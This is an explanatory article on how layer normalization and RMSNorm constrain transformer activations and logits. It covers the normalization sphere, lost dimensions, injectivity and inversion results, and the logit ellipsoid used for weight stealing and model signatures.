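# How layer normalization constrains what a neural network can output, and how networks learn to work around it

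## What does layer normalization do, and where does it sit in a network?

Layer normalization adjusts a list of numbers inside a neural network to have a standard average and spread. It subtracts the average from every number, divides by the standard deviation, and then multiplies and shifts the results by amounts the network learned in training. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) introduced it in *Layer Normalization* to make training faster. Most large language models and many image generators now use it or a close variant.

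If every number in the list doubles, the standard deviation doubles too, so the result of the division is the same and later parts of the network receive no information about the input's overall size. Some tasks require that information. A network can still pass it on by arranging its numbers suitably before the division, and some trained networks appear to do this.

### The computation

A neural network represents whatever it is processing, such as a word or a patch of an image, as a list of numbers. The numbers are activations, and the list is a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ coordinates. Three quantities describe such a vector as a whole:

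$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2}, \qquad \|x\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}.$$

The mean $\mu$ is the average coordinate, the standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how far the coordinates typically lie from the mean, and the norm $\|x\|$ is the length of the vector. For the vector (1, 7, 7, 9), the mean is 6. The coordinates differ from it by −5, 1, 1 and 3. The squares of these differences average 9, so the standard deviation is 3. The norm is the square root of 180, about 13.4.

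Layer normalization turns each coordinate $x_i$ into

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + b_i.$$

The $g_i$ are the gain and the $b_i$ are the bias, with one of each per coordinate. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The small positive constant $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), often 0.00001, prevents division by zero when all the coordinates are equal. The 2016 formula had no epsilon, but *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a reference work on building transformers by hand, includes it for numerical stability. With a gain of 1, a bias of 0 and a negligible epsilon, (1, 7, 7, 9) becomes roughly (−1.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1).

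Most current language models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

The root mean square of (1, 7, 7, 9) is about 6.7, and RMSNorm turns the vector into roughly (0.15, 1.04, 1.04, 1.34). For a vector whose mean is already zero, the two methods give the same answer. Both methods divide the whole vector by a single number, called the scale factor, which the network recomputes for every vector. In this example, the scale factor is 3 for layer normalization and about 6.7 for RMSNorm.

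### Why researchers introduced it

Layer normalization began as a repair to an earlier method. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, had started from the observation that each layer of a deep network has to learn from inputs whose distribution keeps shifting, because the layers below it are learning too. They standardized each activation separately, using its mean and standard deviation over a mini-batch, the small group of training examples that the network processes together. An image classifier trained this way reached the accuracy of the original model in 14 times fewer steps. (Researchers still dispute whether the shifting distributions explain the gain.)

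Ba and colleagues pointed out that batch normalization needs batches of a reasonable size, which rules out learning from one example at a time. It also fits recurrent networks badly. These networks process a sequence step by step, and batch normalization seemed to require separate statistics for each step. If a test sequence was longer than any in training, the extra steps would have no statistics. Ba and colleagues instead took the mean and standard deviation across the activations of one layer for one example. The normalization then doesn't depend on other examples, and the network performs the same computation in training and in use. In recurrent networks, this also stopped the activations from growing or shrinking at every step.

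The change also affects what a network can represent, which matters more here than the speed of training. Once a batch-normalized network has finished training, Ioffe and Szegedy replace the batch statistics with fixed estimates for the whole training set. Each activation $x$ then becomes $ax + c$, with $a$ and $c$ constant. The neighbouring weights can absorb this affine map, and a large activation still comes out larger than a small one. Ioffe and Szegedy considered computing the statistics from a single example but decided against it because doing so changes what a network can represent by "discarding the absolute scale of activations".

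The gain and bias come from the same 2015 paper, which introduced them so that a network could undo the normalization if that worked best. A gain equal to the standard deviation and a bias equal to the mean restore the original activation. This works in batch normalization because both statistics are constants after training. Layer normalization also uses a gain and bias, but they are not guaranteed to undo the normalization, because the standard deviation changes from one input to the next and no fixed gain can match every value.

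Layer normalization is a fixed linear map except for its scale factor, a single number that multiplies the vector and varies with the input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains why the other steps can be folded into the adjacent weights. Subtracting the mean is linear because it removes one fixed direction from the vector, and the gain and bias are constants.

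*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm to save time. Zhang and Sennrich conjectured that layer normalization works because of the rescaling and that subtracting the mean adds little. In one of their tests, a recurrent translation model took 399 seconds per thousand training steps without normalization, 665 with layer normalization and 501 with RMSNorm. Translation quality was about equal under the two methods. On two test sets, layer normalization scored 22.6 and 23.6 in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and RMSNorm scored 22.4 and 23.7. Across all their models, RMSNorm cut running time by 7% to 64% compared with layer normalization.

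### The transformer in brief

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer.

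Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so every token carries a running sum of its original vector and all the layer outputs so far. Elhage and colleagues named this sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and a layer can affect later layers only through what it adds to the stream. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

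Attention layers move information between tokens. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it may look at (in most language models, itself and the earlier ones), and divides by the square root of the key's length in coordinates. This yields one score per token. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

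$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up, and one more learned matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream.

A feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. In the original transformer, this function set negative numbers to zero, the residual stream had 512 coordinates, and each feed-forward layer had 2,048 neurons.

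After the last block, the model multiplies the resulting vector by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, from which the model draws its next token (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the order but gives about 87%, 12% and 2%, so scaling up the logits makes the prediction more confident.

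### Before each layer, after it, and before the output

Vaswani and colleagues normalized after each addition, which is now called post-norm. If $F$ is an attention or feed-forward layer and $x$ is the residual stream, the new stream is $\mathrm{LN}(x + F(x))$. Pre-norm normalizes the layer's input instead, giving $x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$.

The post-norm formula normalizes the residual stream itself, while the pre-norm formula normalizes only the copy that each layer reads. Suppose the stream holds (1, 7, 7, 9) and the layer's output is (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). A post-norm model normalizes their sum, (1.5, 7, 6.5, 9), and passes on roughly (−1.63, 0.36, 0.18, 1.09), so the stream loses its original size. In a pre-norm model, the layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, roughly (−1.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1), and adds its output to the unnormalized original, so the model passes on (1.5, 7, 6.5, 9). The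 residual stream of a pre-norm model therefore stays unnormalized from the first block to the last.

Pre-norm replaced post-norm as the usual choice because it trains more easily. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved for a simplified model that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training. (Gradients determine how training adjusts each weight.) Engineers had coped by using a warm-up, which starts with tiny adjustments and slowly enlarges them. In their experiments, Xiong and colleagues found that a post-norm model trained to translate German into English scored 8.45 BLEU without a warm-up and around 34 with one. Pre-norm models reached comparable results without a warm-up.

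An unnormalized residual stream can reach the output with almost any magnitude. Pre-norm models therefore add a final normalization between the last block and the unembedding, which *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) explains as a way to control the magnitude of the final outputs. Post-norm models don't need this extra step because their last layer already ends in a normalization. In both designs, the unembedding receives a normalized vector, and the logits depend on the residual stream only through that vector.

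### What current models use

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) argues for a return to the older post-norm arrangement, but calls pre-norm the modern standard in language models. *DepthBench* (2026), which compares ways to connect layers, uses pre-norm with RMSNorm as its reference design. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) reports that most openly released language models since 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

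Several prominent models depart from plain pre-norm. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google's open models, normalize both what a layer reads and what it writes, a placement that *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) calls Peri-LN. That paper files OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, under the same heading, though the label fits it badly. OLMo 2 normalizes a layer's output before adding it to the stream, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes the position as "post-norm-like". The formulas are a safer guide than the names:

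| Placement | New residual stream | Is the stream itself normalized? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm (original transformer) | Norm(x + F(x)) | Yes, after every layer |
| Pre-norm (most current language models) | x + F(Norm(x)) | No |
| Both sides (Gemma 2 and 3) | x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | No |
| Layer output only (OLMo 2) | x + Norm(F(x)) | No |

Many models also apply an RMSNorm to the queries and keys inside attention, which, as Sebastian Raschka notes, seems to steady training somewhat.

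Image models are more varied in how they normalize. According to *Bug or Feature$^2$*, the classic vision transformers kept layer normalization, including the step that subtracts the mean. Older image generators use group normalization, which applies the same formula to groups of channels. The Diffusion Transformer and its successors use an adaptive form of layer normalization, in which a small network computes the gain and bias from the requested content and the current stage of generation. The gain in those models therefore varies, but it still does not depend on the size of the vector being normalized.

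In language models, the norm of the residual stream usually grows as it passes through the blocks. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026), a study of 16 openly released models from 9 families, reports growth of several orders of magnitude between the first layers and the last. The learned gains also change with depth. In Meta's Llama 2 7B (2023), about 99% of the gains at the entrance to the feed-forward layers follow a common, nearly steady rise from block to block. Srivastava and Kanan interpret this rise as a code the network uses to mark depth, which is one of several interpretations. The rise is the same for every input, so it sets how strongly a given layer responds in general but carries no information about how large a particular token's vector was.

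## What does normalization erase, and what survives it?

Layer normalization discards two numbers about each vector, its mean and its standard deviation, and keeps everything else. RMSNorm discards only one, the root mean square. This is a small loss for a vector with thousands of coordinates, but it includes the vector's size, which the standard deviation measures.

### From the formula to a sphere

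We leave the gain, bias and epsilon aside for now. Layer normalization first subtracts the mean $\mu$ from each of the $d$ coordinates of $x$, which gives $x' = x - \mu\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones vector. The coordinates of $x'$ add up to zero, because the original coordinates add up to $d\mu$ and the subtraction removes $\mu$ from each of them. This sum is also the dot product of $x'$ with $\mathbf{1}$, so the two vectors are perpendicular. The vectors perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$ form a hyperplane, a flat space with one dimension fewer than the original. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, writes the subtraction as multiplication by a fixed matrix, $\Pi = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}/d$, which projects every vector orthogonally onto the hyperplane.

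Then comes the division. The variance $\sigma^2$ is the average of the squared coordinates of $x'$, so the length of $x'$ is $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Dividing by $\sigma$ leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the length was before:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x'}{\sigma} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x'}{\|x'\|}.$$

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes layer normalization as three steps, which are removing the component along the all-ones vector, rescaling what remains to length one, and multiplying by $\sqrt{d}$.

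Every output thus lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ inside the hyperplane. With three coordinates, that sphere is a circle. With two, it is the pair of points (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the output records only which coordinate was larger. RMSNorm skips the projection, so its outputs can fall anywhere on the full sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. The radius doesn't affect what information gets through, but it does affect training. Zhang and Sennrich found that dividing by the plain norm, which differs from the root mean square only by the constant $\sqrt{d}$, did not work as a layer normalization.

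The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid and tilts the hyperplane, and the bias shifts the whole figure.

### Which vectors become identical

The formula implies that multiplying a vector by a positive number, or adding the same number to all its coordinates, has no effect on the output. In symbols, $\mathrm{LN}(ax + b\mathbf{1}) = \mathrm{LN}(x)$ for every $a > 0$ and every $b$, as long as epsilon is zero. To prove it, note that the new vector has mean $a\mu + b$. Each coordinate's distance from the mean is $a(x_i - \mu)$, so the standard deviation is $a\sigma$, and

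$$\frac{(ax_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{a(x_i-\mu)}{a\sigma} = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The vector (1, 2, 3, 4) has mean 2.5 and standard deviation about 1.118, and its tenfold multiple (10, 20, 30, 40) has mean 25 and standard deviation about 11.18. Normalization maps both to roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Adding 100 to each entry of the first vector, which gives (101, 102, 103, 104), also leaves the output unchanged. Multiplying the vector by a negative number reverses all the signs in the output.

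Layer normalization gives $x$ and $y$ the same output only if $y$ minus its mean is a positive multiple of $x$ minus its mean, which means $y = ax + b\mathbf{1}$ with $a > 0$. The inputs that share an output therefore differ only in two free numbers, $a$ and $b$, so layer normalization reduces $d$ dimensions to $d - 2$. RMSNorm removes only one dimension, because its output depends on $b$ but not on $a$. For example, it maps (1, 2, 3, 4) and (10, 20, 30, 40) to the same (0.37, 0.73, 1.10, 1.46), but it maps (101, 102, 103, 104) to roughly (0.99, 1.00, 1.00, 1.01).

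### Why the gain and bias cannot bring the size back

Normalization turns both (1, 2, 3, 4) and (10, 20, 30, 40) into (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). The gain and bias are applied after this step, so they produce the same output for both inputs. Recovering the first input would take a gain of 1.118 and a bias of 2.5 in every coordinate, while recovering the second would take a gain of 11.18 and a bias of 25.

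Gupta and colleagues support this irreversibility with a counting argument. Layer normalization computes two new statistics for each vector, and a language model normalizes far more than $d$ vectors, so the $2d$ learned numbers in the gain and bias cannot store all the statistics. Their conclusion is right, but the collision is a stronger reason for it and needs only two inputs. Because (1, 2, 3, 4) and (10, 20, 30, 40) normalize to the same vector, no computation that starts from that vector alone, including a deep network, can distinguish them.

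### The epsilon exception

With epsilon back in the formula, adding a constant to all coordinates still has no effect, but the size leaks through slightly. Gokden (2026), in *Power Law Graph Attention*, gives the exact relation. Before the gain and bias, the squared length of the output is

$$d\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon},$$

which is always below $d$ and approaches it as the input grows. Multiplying the input by $c$ has the same effect as dividing epsilon by $c^2$.

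The leak is substantial only when the variance is comparable to epsilon or smaller. In Gokden's example, epsilon is 0.000001 and the input is (0.0001, −0.0001). Without epsilon, the output would be (1, −1). With it, the output is about (0.0995, −0.0995), and doubling the input nearly doubles the output, to (0.1961, −0.1961). Normalization therefore nearly multiplies vectors this small by a fixed number. For (1, 2, 3, 4), an epsilon of 0.00001 shortens the output by only four parts in a million.

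In exact arithmetic, this would change the count of lost dimensions. The output's length rises steadily with the input's size, so the size could be worked out from the length. Layer normalization would then remove only the mean, and RMSNorm would remove nothing. But language models commonly run in 16-bit number formats that keep about three significant digits, so rounding erases a difference in the sixth digit.

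In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) reached the small-vector regime by training models from unusually small starting weights. With these weights, they calculated a variance of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for a vector of 2,048 coordinates, roughly forty times smaller than the common epsilon of 10⁻⁵. Lowering epsilon to 10⁻¹² cut the training loss by about 0.038 in models with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with only about 0.001 when the starting weights were standard. Epsilon can therefore affect how a model trains, but the experiment gives no sign that a trained network uses the leak to carry information about a vector's size.

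In trained models, the smallest vectors tend to occur at the start of the network. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) excludes the token embeddings because its proof requires vectors to stay away from zero, and they come closest to it. Among the remaining vectors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the smallest the paper reports has a size of 0.012 per coordinate and occurs just after the first attention layer. With an epsilon of 0.000001, normalization would leave such a vector about 0.3% short of the sphere.

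### What survives

Layer normalization preserves any property of a vector that stays the same when all the coordinates are shifted by the same amount or scaled by the same positive factor. For example, it turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into approximately (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). In both vectors, the last coordinate is three times as far above the mean as the third. Normalization erases the fact that the last coordinate was four times the first and that both were positive.

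| Property of the input | Survives layer normalization? | Survives RMSNorm? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector | No | No |
| Mean | No | Only relative to the length |
| Signs of the coordinates | No | Yes |
| Ratios between coordinates | No | Yes |
| Ratios between mean-centred coordinates | Yes | Yes |
| Order of the coordinates | Yes | Yes |
| Direction | Yes, after removing the mean | Yes |

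The table describes the vector before the gain and bias are applied. These can change which coordinates are larger or flip their signs, but they are the same for every input, so the next weight matrix can compensate unless a gain is zero.

Much of what researchers look for in language models seems to survive normalization. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) used probes, simple maps trained to read a property off a model's activations, to reconstruct the grammatical tree of a sentence. The best probe recovered 77.55% of the links between words from the raw residual stream and 77.41% from the normalized copy. The gap exceeded 1.5 percentage points only in the deepest layers, where the norm of the stream grows sharply.

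### How much trained models lose

One of the two discarded numbers matters much more than the other. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and recorded the vectors around every normalization layer. They measured the angle between each vector and the all-ones direction, because subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along that direction, which is zero when the angle is 90 degrees.

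| Model | Normalization | Average angle to all-ones | Average length before | Largest length before | Largest length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Layer normalization | 101.5° | 237 | 7,186 | 37 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Layer normalization | 89.6° | 812 | 5,962 | 33 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Layer normalization | 89.9° | 78 | 1,374 | 82 |
| GPT-J 6B | Layer normalization | 88.7° | 111 | 4,758 | 71 |
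| Pythia-6.9B | Layer normalization | 89.3° | 216 | 3,119 | 134 |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 89.5° | 44 | 3,288 | 38 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 90.0° | 12 | 549 | 46 |

(The lengths after normalization include the gain and bias, so they differ from $\sqrt{d}$. They come from the normalization in front of each attention layer.)

In six of the seven models, the angle between the hidden vectors and the all-ones direction is within about a degree of 90. Even in GPT-2 XL, where the angle is 101.5 degrees, only 4% of the squared length lies along that direction. Gupta and colleagues conclude that subtracting the mean is redundant. The Llama models are the better evidence for this. In a model with layer normalization, nothing stored along the all-ones direction can reach a later layer, so storing information there wouldn't help the model. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which preserves that direction,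 yet their hidden vectors are still nearly perpendicular to it. This doesn't show that training steers them away from it, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular. The measurements are consistent with the all-ones direction having no special role.

Normalization removes large differences in vector length between tokens, whether or not those differences were useful to the model. In Llama-2-7B, the average vector has a length of 44 before normalization, and the longest has a length of 3,288, about 75 times as much. After normalization and gain, the longest is 38.

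Removing the mean also makes part of the next weight matrix redundant. Let $y$ be the normalized vector before gain and bias. Its coordinates sum to zero. The gain turns them into $g_i y_i, and multiplying each by $1/g_i$ and summing gives zero again. So, apart from the bias, the output has no component along $(1/g_1, \dots, 1/g_d)$, a direction that Riechers identified. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) prove in *Flat oceans* that adding any multiple of this vector to any row of the next weight matrix leaves the outputs exactly the same, provided that layer's bias is adjusted to match. A matrix with $m$ rows therefore has $m$ such redundant directions.

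*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) measures the effect with the local learning coefficient, a Bayesian measure of a model's effective complexity. The paper analyses a single linear layer with squared error, where each parameter that affects the output adds one half to the coefficient. An $m \times d$ matrix normally has a coefficient of $md/2$. After layer normalization the coefficient is $m(d-1)/2$, a drop of $m/2$. RMSNorm causes no drop because a sphere spans the whole space, while a hyperplane does not. Fixing the vectors' length therefore discards their size without making any weights redundant.

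Chun's experiments mostly match the theory. With four outputs, the measured drop stayed near the predicted 2.0 for inputs of 6 to 18 coordinates. With ten outputs, the estimate was 3.68 with a spread of 2.07, against a prediction of 5.0. Chun attributes this gap to a failure of the estimation method. It is still a conjecture that the same drop occurs in each layer of a deep network. Even if it does, only $1/d$ of the parameters would be idle, or about 0.02% for a vector of 4,096 coordinates.

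### Different prompts still get different states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that language models almost never map different prompts to the same vector, even though normalization merges whole families of vectors. For a standard transformer language model with random starting weights, trained for any finite number of steps, two different prompts lead to different vectors at the last token with probability one.

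Their proof treats the model as a function of its weights. For two prompts, let $h(\theta)$ be the squared distance between their last-token vectors when the weights are $\theta$. Every part of the transformer is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, including layer normalization if epsilon is positive. So $h$ is real-analytic too, which means it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of weights has no chance of hitting. One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out that $h$ is zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in the last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding through to the end. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent steps cannot move the weights into the measure-zero set.

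They also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

The theorem is compatible with the loss of two dimensions because the two results concern different sets of inputs. Layer normalization maps different vectors to the same output when the input can be any point in a continuous space. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so only finitely many vectors can reach a given normalization. Two of them give the same output only if one is exactly a positive multiple of the other plus a constant added to every entry, which has probability zero when the weights are random. Suppose the only possible inputs are (1, 2, 3,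 4) and (10, 20, 31, 40). The second normalizes to about (−1.35, −0.46, 0.51, 1.31), which is close but not equal to the output for the first. Anyone who knows the two possible inputs can therefore tell from the output which one it came from, and so how large the input was.

The same reasoning applies to a whole model. The prompt determines every activation, so a vector that identifies the prompt also identifies the size of every vector the model computes from it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof extends it from internal vectors to the model's output probabilities.

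The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights to 4 bits. Rounding the activations is a harsher test because it directly merges nearby vectors. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a modest number with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers.

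### Recoverable in principle, out of reach for the next layer

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at one layer. It tries a candidate for the first token, runs the model on it up to that layer, and compares the result with the observed vector. When they match, it keeps the token and moves on to the next. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

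SIPIT can rerun a copy of the model as often as necessary, but a layer inside the network only multiplies the normalized vector by a matrix and applies a fixed nonlinear function or an attention step. If two vectors differ mainly in size, their normalized versions are nearly identical, and a matrix with moderate weights maps them to nearly identical results. The remaining differences also follow no simple rule. In the example above, the larger vector has a slightly higher third coordinate, but another large vector might differ in another coordinate.

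Normalization removes the residual stream's length from a layer's input, but the layer's effect depends on that length. In a pre-norm model, a layer adds its output to the unnormalized residual stream, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the same addition can turn a short vector substantially while hardly moving a long one. In Llama-3-8B, where the average vector has length 12 and the longest has length 549, an addition of length 10 at right angles to the stream would rotate the average vector by about 40 degrees and the longest by 1 degree.

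*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this condition "layernorm blindness" and proposes that it causes layers to correct what the previous layer has just written. Two of the paper's own cases don't fit this explanation well. Gemma 2 also normalizes each layer's output, which should make the size of the stream more predictable, yet it shows the pattern more strongly. OLMo 2 shows the pattern too, although its layers read the stream without normalizing it first and so receive its size. Whatever causes the pattern, the insensitivity to size follows directly from the normalization formula. A layer that reads a normalized vector can respond to the vector's original size only if earlier layers encode that size in the vector's direction, clearly enough for a single matrix multiplication to detect.

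## Which outputs does a final normalization make impossible?

A network that computes its output from a normalized vector cannot produce arbitrarily large outputs, because every such vector has the same length. The trained weights set the limit, so a network that outputs a single number has a maximum and a minimum output. In a language model, the normalization confines the logits to a curved surface.

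### The limit on a weighted sum

Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the coordinates of a normalized vector. Let $y$ be that vector before gain and bias, $w$ the weights of the sum, and $\odot$ multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The output is

$$w\cdot(g\odot y+b) = (w\odot g)\cdot y + w\cdot b.$$

The last term is a constant. The other term is a dot product, which is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Since $y$ has length $\sqrt d$,

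$$|\,\text{output} - w\cdot b\,| \le \sqrt{d}\;\|w\odot g\|.$$

With RMSNorm, the output reaches this limit when $y$ points in the same direction as $w\odot g$. With layer normalization, $y$ is always perpendicular to the all-ones vector, so only the part of $w\odot g$ perpendicular to that vector affects the output. The limit is therefore $\sqrt d\,\|\Pi(w\odot g)\|$, where $\Pi$ is the projection that subtracts the mean. Epsilon makes $y$ slightly shorter, so the limit still holds.

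For example, suppose there are four coordinates, the gain is 1, the bias is 0, and the output is the first coordinate, so that $w$ = (1, 0, 0, 0). The limit for RMSNorm is $\sqrt 4 \times 1 = 2$. For layer normalization, subtracting the mean from $w$ leaves (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which has length 0.866, so the limit is 1.73. With layer normalization, the inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1,000,000, 0, 0, 0) both give 1.73, and no input gives 2.

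Adding layers after the final normalization can raise the limit on the output but can't remove it. The normalized vectors form a closed and bounded set, and every continuous function has a largest and a smallest value on such a set.

### Logits on an ellipsoid

Each logit of a language model is a weighted sum of this kind. If $U$ is the unembedding, the vector of logits is

$$z = U(g\odot y+b) = Ay + c, \qquad A = U\,\mathrm{diag}(g), \quad c = Ub.$$

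Like the gain, the unembedding is linear, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to recover part of a model's weights from its outputs. If different vectors $y$ always give different logits, we can work backwards from $z$ to $y$ with the pseudoinverse $A^+$, and the condition that $y$ has length $\sqrt d$ becomes an equation for the logits:

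$$\|A^{+}(z-c)\|^2 = d.$$

Layer normalization also removes the mean, so its ellipsoid has one fewer dimension. Khilar notes in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) that an outsider can use this difference to tell which normalization a model uses.

A toy model shows what the equation rules out. It has two coordinates, an RMSNorm with a gain of 1 and no bias, and three tokens, A, B and C, with unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The logits are then $y_1$, $y_2$ and $-y_1-y_2$. They always sum to zero, so they lie on a plane. Because the RMSNorm also forces $y_1^2 + y_2^2 = 2$, they are confined to an ellipse within that plane.

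If the final vector is (1, 0), RMSNorm turns it into (1.41, 0), and the logits are 1.41, 0 and −1.41. Softmax then gives token A a probability of 76.8%, B 18.7% and C 4.5%. The final vector (100, 0) gives exactly the same probabilities, whereas without normalization it would make A all but certain. No final vector can give A more than about 78.7%. The toy model also can't give all three tokens equal probabilities, because that would require three logits of zero, and that point is at the centre of the ellipse rather than on it.

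### Why the limit seldom matters for words

Real models have far more room than the toy model. For two tokens $i$ and $j$ with unembedding rows $u_i$ and $u_j$, and a normalization without bias, the gap between the logits obeys

$$|z_i - z_j| \le \sqrt d\;\|(u_i-u_j)\odot g\|.$$

If $d$ is 4,096 and the gain-weighted rows for two tokens differ by a vector of norm 1, the gap between their logits can be at most 64. (A bias would shift the range of possible gaps by a constant.) A gap of 64 makes one token about $6\times10^{27}$ times as probable as the other, which is more than any prediction about text needs. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, giving one token a probability of 99.9% while the others share the rest equally requires a logit lead of 18.7 over each of them. If the row differences have norm 1, the final vector could produce that lead even at an angle of 73 degrees to each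 difference. Training could also lengthen the rows if larger gaps were useful.

The shape of the surface, however, constrains every prediction. Without a final normalization, a model could make the same prediction more confident by lengthening its final vector, but normalization removes the effect of length. If the normalization has no bias, the ellipsoid is centred on zero, and a ray from zero crosses it exactly once. The model can therefore produce logits in a given ratio, such as 2 to 1 to 0, at only one scale.

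To become more confident, the model has to change the direction of its final vector, which also changes the proportions between the logits. This change can be small if the unembedding barely responds to some direction. Shifting some of the vector's length into that direction shrinks all the logits by nearly the same factor, which lowers the model's confidence. Some neurons in language models seem to adjust confidence this way.

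Users can rescale the logits with a setting called temperature, which divides them all by a chosen number before the softmax. This moves the logits from the model's ellipsoid to a larger or smaller copy of it.

The normalizations inside the blocks also limit the logits, though more loosely than the final normalization does. *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)*, a forum post, derives this looser limit. Each layer receives a vector of limited length, so its output has limited length too. The residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding and finitely many such outputs, so its length is also limited. This argument doesn't use the final normalization, so it applies to a model that lacks one. The resulting region is solid rather than a surface, so it allows longer and shorter versions of the same logit vector. In a pre-norm language model, then, it is the final normalization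 that prevents the model from sharpening a prediction by lengthening its final vector.

### Recognizing a model by its ellipsoid

Different models have different ellipsoids, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, used them to identify which model produced an output. Companies that sell access to a model reveal at most log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax outputs. These differ from the logits only by a constant added to every entry, so subtracting the mean from either gives the same vector. The centred logits also lie on an ellipsoid, because subtracting the mean is linear. To test an output, Finlayson and colleagues undo the unembedding, bias and gain, then check whether the resulting vector has the length that normalization produces.

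Finlayson and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss 20B, plus a version of OLMo 2 saved shortly before the end of its training. Models can also differ in the flat subspace that contains their logits, which would have made them easy to identify. To remove that clue, the researchers used only the tokens that all the models share and moved each model's outputs into every other model's subspace, keeping the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the originals. The model that had generated an output still matched it best, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final OLMo 2 from the earlier version.

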